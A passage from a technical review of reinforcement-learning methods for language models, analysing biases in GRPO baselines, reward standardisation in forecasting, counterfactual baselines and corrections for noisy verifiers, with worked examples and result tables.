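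An unbiased alternative is to multiply the length term by the measured accuracy gap itself. He, Zhou and colleagues tried this and got lower average accuracy and longer responses than with the original method at all three model sizes. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the bias, because the variant also weakens the length reward. Gaps in the running example average about 0.2 in size, which makes the length reward about five times weaker, and halving the length reward in the original method also lowered accuracy.

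On four mathematics benchmarks, CARE was more accurate on average than GRPO and used fewer tokens. Qwen3-4B averaged 57.4% with 6,907 tokens under CARE, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 tokens under GRPO. Qwen3-8B averaged 59.6% with 7,707 tokens, compared with 58.6% and 8,371. As with the noisy step rewards of Yue and colleagues, averaging over many questions can produce a useful signal from directions that are often wrong. But averaging would not remove the error caused by cutting responses off at 6,144 tokens during training. Some long responses probably failed only because of this limit, which makes short reasoning look better than it is.

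### Groups that are neither all right nor all wrong

In GRPO, a group in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails has advantages of zero. Only mixed groups train the model, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that the mean reward of a mixed group is a biased estimate of the success rate p. The overall average of the group mean r̄ is p. All-right groups, which occur with probability p^G, contribute p^G to it, and all-wrong groups contribute nothing. Mixed groups must supply the rest, so

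E[r̄ | mixed] = (p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

With G = 8 and p = 0.1, 57% of groups are mixed, and their mean reward averages 0.1/0.57 = 0.176. The bias is upwards for every prompt with a success rate below 50% and downwards for every one above it. It shrinks quickly as group size increases, and at G = 16 the average would be 0.123.

A baseline that is too high makes advantages too low. Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO gives correct answers too little credit on hard prompts and penalises wrong answers too little on easy ones, so it learns too little from hard prompts. For a correct rollout at p = 0.1, the average advantage in a mixed group is 0.7875, while the true advantage, 1 − p, is 0.9.

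The ratio of these two numbers is 7/8, because GRPO's advantages are always 7/8 of RLOO's. In mixed groups, wrong answers have an average advantage of −0.168, which is too negative, since the true value is −0.1. But 48% of wrong answers are in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero. Averaged over all groups, a wrong answer's advantage is −0.0875, again exactly 7/8 of the true value. Yang and colleagues state that the group mean is unbiased when nothing conditions on the group being mixed, and that their theorem concerns only the conditional average.

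They also checked the effect on 50 real prompts from the MATH training set, each of which had produced exactly one correct answer in eight. When each prompt was sampled 128 times, only 24 of the 50 had a measured success rate below one in eight. On a second dataset, 15 of 50 did. The theorem takes a prompt's success rate as given, but a training algorithm has only a group of sampled answers. Whether that group's mean is too high depends on how many prompts of each difficulty the dataset contains.

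### When discarding groups changes the gradient

For right-or-wrong rewards, a short formula shows what any such rule does to training. Let A₁ be the average advantage of a correct rollout and A₀ that of a wrong one, with discarded rollouts counted as zero. A correct rollout contributes ∇p to the expected gradient for each unit of advantage, and a wrong one −∇p, so the expected gradient on the prompt is

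(A₁ − A₀)∇p

This holds when the advantage depends on a rollout only through its reward, before any clipping or length normalisation. The direction on each prompt is therefore right whenever A₁ is larger than A₀, and a rule can only change how much the prompt counts relative to others. With the plain group mean, A₁ − A₀ is 7/8 for every p.

Ignoring groups that aren't mixed changes nothing, since they contribute zero gradient anyway. A trainer might instead replace them by drawing new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. A prompt with p = 0.1 is then kept 57% of the time, and its average gradient when kept is 1/0.57 times its average over all groups. These two factors cancel, so every prompt keeps its relative weight and the whole gradient grows by a common factor, as if the learning rate had been raised. The average gradient from a kept group for this prompt is 1.54 times the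 true gradient, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that GRPO learns too little from it.

If the same prompt is instead sampled again until it gives a mixed group, it always survives, so nothing offsets the larger gradient. Permanently deleting prompts after an all-wrong group also changes the weights. The prompt with p = 0.1 would be deleted on the first pass 43% of the time, and one with p = 0.5 only 0.4% of the time.

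The table gives a prompt's weight under several rules, relative to a prompt that the model solves half the time. Each prompt has eight rollouts.

| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, all groups | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed groups only, new prompts fill the batch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same prompt resampled until mixed | 1.74 | 1 | 1.74 |
| Group mean, divided by standard deviation | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
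| Average over successful rollouts only | 2.86 | 1 | 0.56 |

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes such weights as changes of objective. Training maximises the average of a function h(p), whose slope is the weight, instead of the average success rate. For GRPO with division by the standard deviation, h is close to arcsin√p. With unlimited rollouts, the relative weight at p = 0.1 would be 1.67 instead of 1.25, so in this case a larger group moves the gradient further from the gradient of the average success rate.

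The last row discards failures on purpose. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that models should maximise the log-likelihood of success, log p, and that ordinary reinforcement learning is only a first-order approximation to this. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, which gives a prompt with p = 0.1 five times the weight of one with p = 0.5. As *RL2ML* (2026) sets out, the method averages ∇log π over a group's successful rollouts and uses zero if there are none. Given at least one success, the average is unbiased for ∇p/p. A group has a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G, so the weight is

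(1 − (1 − p)^G)/p

At p = 0.1 and G = 8 this is 5.7 instead of 10. The shortfall comes from groups without a success, and more rollouts reduce it. For any fixed G, the estimator is unbiased for a truncated version of log p, the sum of pass@k/k for k from 1 to G, where pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Whether it is biased therefore depends on whether the intended objective is log p or the truncated version.

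### Reweighting by difficulty

To correct the bias they describe, Yang and colleagues introduce HA-DW (history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting). It keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy over recent batches. It multiplies each correct rollout's advantage by λ exp(C − r̄) and each wrong rollout's by λ exp(r̄ − C), where λ is a constant and r̄ is the group's success rate. With C = 0.5 and one success in a group of eight, these factors are 1.45λ for the correct rollout and 0.69λ for the wrong ones.

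Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 25.7% to 27.1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Five repeated runs of the 4B model gave 77.9% on MATH500 with HA-DW and 75.4% without, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. When the total number of generated tokens was the same, the 4B model's average was still 1.5 points higher with HA-DW.

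HA-DW's gain probably doesn't come from correcting a bias. Every run left filtering off, so the all-right and all-wrong groups stayed in the batch and the group mean needed no correction. Doubling the group size to 16 removes about 70% of the conditional bias at p = 0.1, but it raised the 4B model's average only to 47.0%, a quarter of the gain from HA-DW with eight rollouts.

Another explanation, suggested by the formula for the expected gradient, is that HA-DW changes the prompts' relative weights. With standardised advantages and C = 0.5, the weight rises from 1.25 to 1.62 both for a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and for an easy one with p = 0.9. The easy prompt gains weight because the larger penalties for wrong answers outweigh the smaller rewards for right ones. At C = 0.7, the weights are 1.90 for the hard prompt and 1.34 for the easy one. In both cases the easy prompt counts for more than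 under GRPO, although Yang and colleagues say that the method reduces the exploitation of easy prompts. Their results fit a benefit from extra weight on both hard and easy prompts, since applying HA-DW only to hard prompts gave 48.2%, slightly less than the full method.

Part of the gain remains unexplained. The average was 47.4% at λ = 1, and the best result came at λ = 1.3. But λ multiplies every advantage equally, and AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, largely cancels such a factor. Extra weight on hard prompts is also a drawback when the scorer makes mistakes on them. After Yang and colleagues flipped the rewards of some hard prompts, the lead over GRPO fell from 2.2 points to 0.6.

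### CoRPO's clipped baseline

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, object to the group mean for a different reason. It often falls below the true expected reward, which makes every advantage in the group too high. They treated the mean of 128 rollouts as the truth, drew groups of eight from those rollouts, and found overestimated advantages in nearly half the cases. But any unbiased estimate with a roughly symmetric error is too low about half the time. They acknowledge that the group mean is unbiased, and their argument depends on overestimates doing more harm than underestimates do good.

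Their second concern is graded rewards. They train Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions is correct, with rewards of 1 and 0.5 for right judgements and −1 and −2 for wrong ones. If a group averages −1.125, a wrong judgement with a reward of −1 gets an advantage of +0.125. In one early batch, 18% of rollouts were wrong but had positive advantages. CoRPO prevents this by using max(0, r̄) as the baseline, so no wrong judgement can have a positive advantage.

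Clipping the baseline is another use of the positive part, but it barely affects the expected gradient. A baseline affects that gradient only through its dependence on the rollout's own reward. Raising one reward by 1 raises the mean of eight by 1/8, and the clipped mean by between 0 and 1/8. Differences between rewards therefore keep between 7/8 and all of their size in the expected gradient, with or without clipping (again before any division by the standard deviation). The positive advantages of wrong judgements do not bias GRPO either. They make a reward of −1 more likely relative to −2, which is correct because −1 is the higher reward. Clipping does change the noise, and the balance in each update between raising some probabilities and lowering others.

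With the clipped baseline, filtering also changes the gradient. Garg and colleagues discard groups in which all rewards are equal. Those groups would contribute nothing to the gradient if the baseline were the group mean, but with the clipped baseline a group of eight rewards of −1 has eight advantages of −1, so discarding it removes part of the gradient. In a simplified version with rewards of 1 and −1, filtering lowers the weight of a prompt with p = 0.1 from 2.00 to 1.52, but that of a prompt with p = 0.5 only from 1.88 to 1.87. This may be one reason CoRPO learned hard problems more slowly. Midway through training on code, it solved 75.6% of the hard problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end, the figures were 80.9% and 81.7%.

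The final results are mixed:

| Training data | Test data | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0% | 47.2% |

Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation, because CoRPO leads on the subject the model was not trained on. The test sets contain 157 mathematics problems and 196 coding problems, so gaps of one or two points may well be due to chance.

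## Learning from outcomes that are partly chance

In forecasting, the reward is noisy even before logarithms, thresholds or filters distort the estimate, because it depends on whether an event happened. A model that gives an event its true chance of 60% still scores poorly 40% of the time. Sampling more rollouts does little to reduce this noise, because every forecast for a question is scored against the same outcome.

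### Why more rollouts keep the same luck

Two scores are common. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Training uses the negative of the Brier score as the reward. Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

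Let q be the event's true probability, p₀ the direct forecast and p₁ the forecast after reasoning. The gain in log score is log(p₁/p₀) if the event happens and log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it does not, so

mean gain = q log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

As with RLP's reward, this average equals a reduction in cross-entropy. A quantity that takes two values has a variance of q(1 − q) times the squared gap between them. Here the gap is the change in log-odds:

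variance = q(1 − q) × [ log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ]²

Suppose reasoning moves a forecast from 0.5 to 0.6, and 0.6 is the true probability. The log score rises by 0.182 if the event happens and falls by 0.223 if it does not. The mean gain is 0.020, and the standard deviation is √0.24 × 0.405 = 0.199, ten times as large. The standard error over n events is 0.199/√n, which falls to the size of the mean gain only at n = 97. Detecting the gain with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 760 events.

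If reasoning moves a forecast a small distance d to the true probability q, the total gain in score has an expected value equal to its standard deviation after about 4q(1 − q)/d² events. This number is the same for the Brier score and every other smooth proper scoring rule, because a steeper score increases the expected gain and the standard deviation by the same factor.

More rollouts on the same event reduce only the noise from sampling thoughts. If half of the thoughts lead to a forecast of 0.55 and half to 0.65, while the direct forecast is 0.5, the gain from one rollout has a mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.225. Averaging eight rollouts on the same event lowers the standard deviation to 0.204, and no number of rollouts can bring it below 0.201. Averaging one rollout on each of eight independent events lowers it to 0.080.

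Forecasting the same event on several dates has a similar limit. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast at several points before each event resolved, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. This gave the model more varied evidence, but still at most 1,028 independent outcomes to learn from. Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on a test where equal probabilities for all options score 0.771. Training on several dates did better than training on one date per event.

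### How standardising rewards overconfidence

When outcomes are partly chance, one detail of GRPO can reverse what the model learns. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, half of the rollouts forecast 0.5 and half forecast 0.9, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

| | Event happens (60%) | It does not (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Reward of 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.33 |
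| Advantage of 0.9, group mean subtracted | +0.12 | −0.28 | −0.04 |
| Advantage of 0.9, also divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.20 |

The forecast of 0.9 is worse on average, and subtracting the group mean correctly gives it a negative average advantage. But the standard deviation of the group's rewards is 0.12 when the event happens and 0.28 when it does not, so dividing by it makes the forecast's large loss the same size as its small gain. As in CARE's length reward, only the direction of the difference then affects the advantage. The 0.9 forecast gets the higher reward 60% of the time, so its average advantage becomes positive.

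The problem does not go away as the forecasts improve. When a group's forecasts lie close together, any smooth proper score is nearly a straight line across them, rising if the event happens and falling if it does not. Standardising removes the slopes of both lines. A forecast z standard deviations above the group's mean forecast then gets an advantage of about +z if the event happens and −z if it does not, which averages

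(2q − 1) × z

For every event with a chance q above 50%, the division favours the higher forecasts in the group, however high they already are. Without it, the average advantage is proportional to q minus the group's mean forecast, so training stops pushing the forecasts once their mean reaches q.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this behaviour in experiments. They first built a minimal model that chooses one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for questions in 20 categories with known success rates. The reward was the log score. With standard GRPO, the model ended up choosing 0.01 for every category with a success rate below 50% and 0.99 for every category above 50%. With PPO, RLOO or GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, it learned the true rates.

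They then trained Qwen3-4B to forecast whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The labels came from a large CRISPR experiment. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Ranking is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher forecast than a random negative one.

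| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Ranking, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy barely shows the damage, because it counts only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%. GRPO could have reached a lower calibration error on the CRISPR data, however. Bereket and Leskovec chose the other checkpoints by their reward on validation data. They took GRPO's from the same step to see where training was heading, although its validation reward had started to drop much earlier. Clipping the updates, another source of bias in these algorithms, made no visible difference.

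They also give an approximation for large groups, in which standardising divides the term for each answer, "yes" or "no", by the standard deviation of the rewards when that answer is correct. Ye and colleagues extend this to events with several possible outcomes. In large groups, the update acts as if outcome k had a probability proportional to q(k)/σ(k), where q(k) is its true probability and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens. In the example above, the weights are 0.6/0.12 = 5 and 0.4/0.28 = 1.43, so the model is trained as if the 60% event had a probability of 78%. With three or more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. When Ye and colleagues put the division back into their own training, probability scores got worse but the accuracy of the top choice hardly changed.

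### Levy's coin flips

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a thesis by Amit Levy, measures how much outcome noise slows learning when the true probability is known. Levy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in three ways on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K with answers between 25 and 75. In the regular version, the reward depended on the squared distance from the correct answer. In the randomised version, a single weighted coin flip replaced the correct answer with 100 or 0, so an answer of 60 had a 60% chance of becoming 100, and the reward depended on the distance from the replacement. The third version rewarded only the correct format. Levy evaluated all three by how often the model gave the original answer.

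The first two randomised runs differed only in their coin flips. One ended close to the regular version and the other close to the format-only version, so Levy ran more. After 512 examples, the randomised runs averaged about 65% correct with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. The regular version reached 75% and format-only training about 67.5%.

Levy concludes that the noisy labels were usually worse than no labels. The evidence for that is thin, since the gap to format-only training is one standard deviation. The gap of four standard deviations to the regular version is much more convincing, and the algebra of the squared error explains it. For a forecast p and an outcome y,

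−(p − y)² = −(p − q)² + 2(p − q)(y − q) − (y − q)²

The first term is the whole reward a forecast would get if it were scored against the true probability instead of the outcome. The middle term is luck, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2|p − q|√(q(1 − q)). The last term is the same for every rollout on the question, so subtracting the group mean removes it. For a forecast of 0.5 on a 60% event, the first term is −0.01, while the middle term has a standard deviation of 0.098.

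The randomised runs had another problem besides noise. Levy used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, and these standardised rewards push the model towards the wrong number. On a problem whose answer is 60, they push it above 60 on average. In a note added in October 2026, Levy acknowledges that the division weakens the thesis's results on learning from outcomes. Repeating the runs without it would show how much of the gap was due to chance alone.

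### Market prices as labels

Nobody knows the true probability of a real event, but prices in a prediction market can be used as an estimate. Traders buy and sell shares that pay one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Levy trained three Qwen2.5 models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, using current prices as labels. The prompt included a short summary of relevant news. The reward was the expected log score, calculated as if the market's probability were true.

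On the last 128 questions, the three Qwen models averaged between −0.31 and −0.42 on this measure, compared with −0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Qwen models had been trained to match market prices and Claude had not, so the comparison tests imitation of those prices as much as forecasting. An earlier attempt to train on the outcomes of resolved questions failed, and the models ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy attributes this to noise in the outcomes, but those runs also used different questions and a Wikipedia search tool instead of news summaries, and standardised rewards would more naturally have produced overconfidence than answers of 50%.

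Training on market prices instead of outcomes reduces noise but passes on any bias in the prices. If the market gives a 65% chance to events that happen 60% of the time, the model learns to predict 65%, and training on more questions of the same kind will not correct the error. Outcome labels are far noisier on each question, but their errors average out over many questions, and they can teach the model to disagree with the market when the market is wrong. Which label is better depends on how many resolved questions are available and how accurate the prices are. With 512 questions and a liquid market, there is a strong case for using prices.

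### Training on real outcomes

Training on outcomes can work when there is more data. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. A second set of runs added 100,000 automatically generated questions. Each prompt contained news headlines from before a chosen prediction date, and the reward was the negative Brier score. All 1,265 test questions had prediction dates after the last training question resolved.

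The model trained on each question once, in chronological order. When questions were repeated, it overfitted severely by learning the outcomes themselves. This rules out repeated passes, a common way to get more out of a small dataset, because they reuse the same chance outcomes, just as extra rollouts do.

The runs include a controlled comparison of GRPO with and without the division by the standard deviation. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. Some extreme forecasts are justified, but the model also gave probabilities of 0 to events it had described as merely unlikely. Turtel and colleagues attribute the difference to the effect in the worked example above.

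Removing it made the model sometimes switch between English and Chinese in the middle of a response or write fragments of nonsense, so the larger runs included penalties for such text. The table gives the results of these runs and includes ReMax, another algorithm that subtracts a baseline and does not standardise.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
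| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, ensemble of seven | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a leading reasoning model when the work began, but was well behind the market. Even so, its forecasts contained information that the prices did not. In a simulation that traded one share on every question, the ReMax ensemble made $52 on $433 of bets, the GRPO version made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39.

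We can use the results above to estimate how much these profits could vary by luck. Apart from a one-cent fee, the profit on each trade is the outcome minus the price, or the price minus the outcome, so its average square is the market's Brier score of 0.151. If the 1,265 questions were independent, the total profit would have a standard deviation of √(1,265 × 0.151) ≈ $14. A profit of $52 is therefore hard to explain by luck, but the $13 lead over o1 could easily be luck. Related questions tend to resolve together, which makes the uncertainty larger than this estimate.

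In a follow-up, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to Qwen3-32B, improving its Brier score by 27% and halving its calibration error. The same group then compared five proper scoring rules as rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 news questions, with eight rollouts each and no division by the standard deviation. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186 on 965 test questions, and training with four of the rules lowered this to between 0.165 and 0.168.

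The fifth rule reached only 0.173. It concentrates its weight on forecasts near 50%, but only 27% of the training events happened. This fits the earlier calculation. Using a different proper rule changes how much each kind of question counts, but does not reduce the number of events needed to learn about one kind. The log and Brier scores were nearly tied on accuracy, at 0.165 each, and training with the log score gave better calibration (0.043 against 0.057). The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences between rules may be chance.

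Calibration is also weak evidence of the quality of the thoughts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single realised outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalises the outcome. After an unlikely event, the thought with the most confident argument for it gets the highest reward in its group, even if the argument was poor. When rewards keep their natural scale, other events penalise such arguments, but only if there are enough of those events.

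### Holding the luck fixed

A forecast does not normally change the event, so one outcome can be used to score any number of forecasts. When an agent acts, however, two attempts at the same game meet different obstacles, so a difference in their returns (total rewards) reflects both its actions and luck. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) remove part of this luck by asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and everything else had unfolded the same way.

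Their method, REINFORCE Look Back (RLB), starts from one real trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. From a state in that trajectory, RLB generates m − 1 alternative trajectories by resampling the agent's actions while keeping the environment's randomness the same. In a running game, for example, the agent might jump instead of taking a step as the same cactus approaches. RLB then computes baselines as RLOO does, except that in RLOO the environment's randomness differs between trajectories.

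Kim and colleagues prove that RLB's gradient is unbiased under three conditions, even though RLB seems to break the rule about baselines by building the alternatives from what happened after the action being scored. The environment's randomness must be independent of the randomness in the agent's choices, the alternatives must use fresh action choices, and the counterfactuals must be exact. An alternative then depends on the real trajectory only through the environment's randomness, which contains no information about the action.

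To keep the gradient estimate unbiased, a mechanism only has to reproduce the transition probabilities exactly. Many mechanisms can do this while differing in what would have happened under another action, and the choice among them affects only the variance. In RiverSwim, a small test problem about swimming against a current, every mechanism tried gave the correct average gradient. The variance was about half that of RLOO near the best policy and about the same as RLOO's for a random policy.

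### When shared luck helps

Sharing luck does not always reduce the variance. Kim and colleagues split the return into two parts. The first is the average return over the agent's choices for a given state of luck, with standard deviation σ_luck. The second is the effect of the particular actions. Let σ_inter be the largest standard deviation, over possible choices, of that effect as luck varies. RLB is guaranteed to have no more variance than RLOO if

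σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) × σ_inter

For groups of four, luck must be at least 3.8 times the interaction. If the same action is better whatever the luck, σ_inter can be small and subtracting the shared luck only helps. But if luck determines which action is better, a group that shares a single draw of luck can give a strong signal in the wrong direction.

The condition is sufficient but sometimes stricter than necessary. In a test with two actions and groups of four, the theory predicted that RLB and RLOO would have equal variance at a ratio of 1.58, and the measured variances were equal there. RLB had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO with no common luck, and 0.35 times at a ratio of 3.

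In forecasting, sharing one outcome across rollouts makes the gradient estimate noisier than giving each rollout its own. Suppose that, in the earlier example with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 for a 60% event, one parameter sets the chance of saying 0.9, currently 50%. Under the Brier reward, σ_luck and σ_inter are both 0.196, since the outcome decides which forecast scores better. The true gradient is −0.02. With eight rollouts sharing one outcome, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.100, and unlimited rollouts would lower it only to 0.098. If each rollout could face its own independent replay of the event, eight would give 0.053. RLB has nothing to add to ordinary group training on forecasts, which already has perfect counterfactuals but needs more independent outcomes.

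RLB has the same floor. In one experiment, an agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and should choose the same number, but large random noise disturbs its choice before the reward is computed. With noise of standard deviation 60 and a budget of 256 trajectories per batch, the gradient variances were:

| Group size m | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLB | 8,318 | 5,964 | 5,946 | 7,214 | 16,426 |
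| RLOO | 400,882 | 267,586 | 229,721 | 214,363 | 203,740 |

RLB's variance is 12 to 48 times lower at these group sizes. It rises again in large groups, because a batch of 256 then contains fewer independent draws of luck. After ten million interactions, RLB with groups of four averaged a reward of −25.5, where the best possible is 0. RLOO's best result was −55.6, with groups of 16.

### Learning the counterfactuals

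Outside a simulator, nobody can rerun the world with the same random events, so a model has to predict what would have happened after a different action. An ordinary world model predicts what happens after an action. A counterfactual world model is also given what actually happened, and predicts only what another action would have changed. This can be much easier when the environment is complicated but the action's effect is simple. At the highest noise level in the number-matching experiment, the learned counterfactual model produced a bias of 0.3% of the gradient's size, compared with 179% for RLOO with an ordinary learned model.

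Errors in the model's predicted returns bias the gradient. Kim and colleagues bound this bias by the average absolute error in the expected return of an alternative, multiplied by the largest possible size of ∇log π. Generating more alternatives from the same model does not reduce the bias. Training the model on more data does reduce it, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N pairs of transitions affected by the same chance factors, provided that the pairs cover the situations the agent meets and the class of models considered includes the correct one.

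Such pairs are usually unavailable for real environments. The team therefore tried the browser game Chrome Dino, in which a dinosaur avoids cacti and birds, using a model trained only on ordinary recordings. They changed the game so that jumping, ducking and standing were each right for some obstacles. The model infers the random noise that would have generated an observed frame, then generates a new frame from the same noise and a different action.

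| Method | Collisions per obstacle | Spread between 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, true simulator | 7.3% | 14.2 |
| RLOO, learned model | 7.9% | 14.1 |
| RLB, true simulator | 3.3% | 0.4 |
| RLB, learned model | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| PPO | 3.3% | 0.9 |

The spread is a standard deviation in percentage points, and RLOO's is so large that a few failed runs probably account for much of its average. PPO, which needs no counterfactuals, did as well as RLB with the true simulator. RLB's advantages on this game are therefore that its results are steadier and that, with the learned model, it needs one real trajectory per group instead of four.

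A small classifier given the reconstructed noise could identify the action taken with 98% accuracy, although noise that belongs only to the environment should contain no information about the action. If that information reached the generated alternatives, the baseline would depend on the action. The information apparently did not reach them, because a classifier given the generated frames identified the action 53% of the time, no better than the 55% it achieved from the context alone.

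Direct measurements at three stages of training also show that the bias was small. It was detectable only at the earliest stage, where its square was less than 2% of the squared error of a single batch. Even that could matter if it persisted, since averaging about 60 such batches would reduce the noise to the size of the bias. The learned model's more immediate drawback was variance, which was 1.4 to 2.3 times that of RLB with the true simulator.

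## Errors in verifiers and reward models that more rollouts do not remove

More rollouts do not remove systematic errors in a verifier or reward model, because the same one scores every rollout. Similarly, generating more alternatives from a learned model of a game does not correct that model's errors.

### Two error rates

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ0 (a false positive) and rejects a right one with probability ρ1 (a false negative). If the true success rate is μ, the measured rate tends to

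(1 − ρ1)μ + ρ0(1 − μ) = ρ0 + cμ, where c = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1

When the verifier has the same error rates on reasoned and direct answers, ρ0 cancels in the difference and the measured benefit is cΔ. In the running example, the true success rates are 0.60 and 0.50. If ρ0 is 0.1 and ρ1 is 0.2, the measured rates tend to 0.52 and 0.45, so the measured benefit is 0.07 instead of 0.10. Detecting it takes about 800 rollouts in each mode, compared with 385 without verifier errors.

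Error rates that differ between the modes can be worse, because they can create an apparent benefit where none exists. Suppose both modes succeed half the time, and the verifier rejects 10% of right answers in either mode. It accepts 10% of wrong direct answers but 30% of wrong reasoned ones, because the working makes them look convincing. The measured success rates are then 0.60 with reasoning and 0.50 without, the same as the true rates in the running example. With 385 rollouts in each mode, the usual test would find a benefit 80% of the time, and more rollouts would make this false result more likely. CounterRoute, which trains a model to choose when to think, would reward thinking here even with its margin of 0.05.

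If both modes have the same success rate μ, the false benefit is (1 − μ) times the difference in ρ0 minus μ times the difference in ρ1. A checker that rejects direct answers more often because of their format therefore also makes reasoning look useful.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while unit tests and language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. In one audit they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected mathematics responses were correct.

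A judge can be almost useless even when its error counts don't make this obvious. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. To get ρ0 and ρ1, we need to divide the wrong acceptances by the number of wrong answers and the wrong rejections by the number of right answers. If R of the answers were right, the judge's ρ0 was 168/(500 − R) and its ρ1 was 81/R, which sum to at least 0.96 whatever R is. So c was at most 0.04 on this sample, and the judge's verdicts contained almost no information about correctness.

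### Backward and forward corrections

If the error rates are known, a simple formula can undo them. The backward correction of Cai and colleagues replaces the observed reward r̃ with

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ0)/c

At ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and a wrong one averages 0, so the corrected reward is unbiased. Its variance is 1/c² times that of the observed reward, which is about twice as much here and more than six times as much at c = 0.4. The correction restores the size of the estimated benefit but does not reduce the number of rollouts needed.

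Estimating the benefit of thinking requires separate error rates for each mode. In the example where thinking is useless, correcting each mode with its own rates gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 with thinking and (0.50 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.5 without it, so the false benefit disappears. Using the average false positive rate of 0.2 for both modes would instead give corrected rates of 0.57 and 0.43, increasing the false benefit from 0.10 to 0.14.

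The forward correction needs only ρ1. It multiplies ∇log π by ρ1 for an accepted answer and by ρ1 − 1 for a rejected one. In this example, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and −c for a wrong one. Lowering the probability of wrong answers raises the probability of right ones, and the expected update is c times the true gradient.

But the uncorrected reward already has that expected gradient. The forward weight is r̃ − (1 − ρ1), the observed reward minus a constant baseline, and the backward correction subtracts a baseline and rescales the reward. If the error rates are the same for every answer, neither correction changes the direction of the expected update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that standardising the rewards within each group afterwards, as GRPO does, would cancel both corrections, so they leave that step out of the corrected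 runs. Those runs therefore differ from ordinary noisy GRPO in how they compute advantages as well as in the correction.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with different numbers of rollouts per prompt:

| Rollouts | Clean rewards | Noisy, uncorrected | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33.5% | 24.2% | 32.8% | 33.4% |
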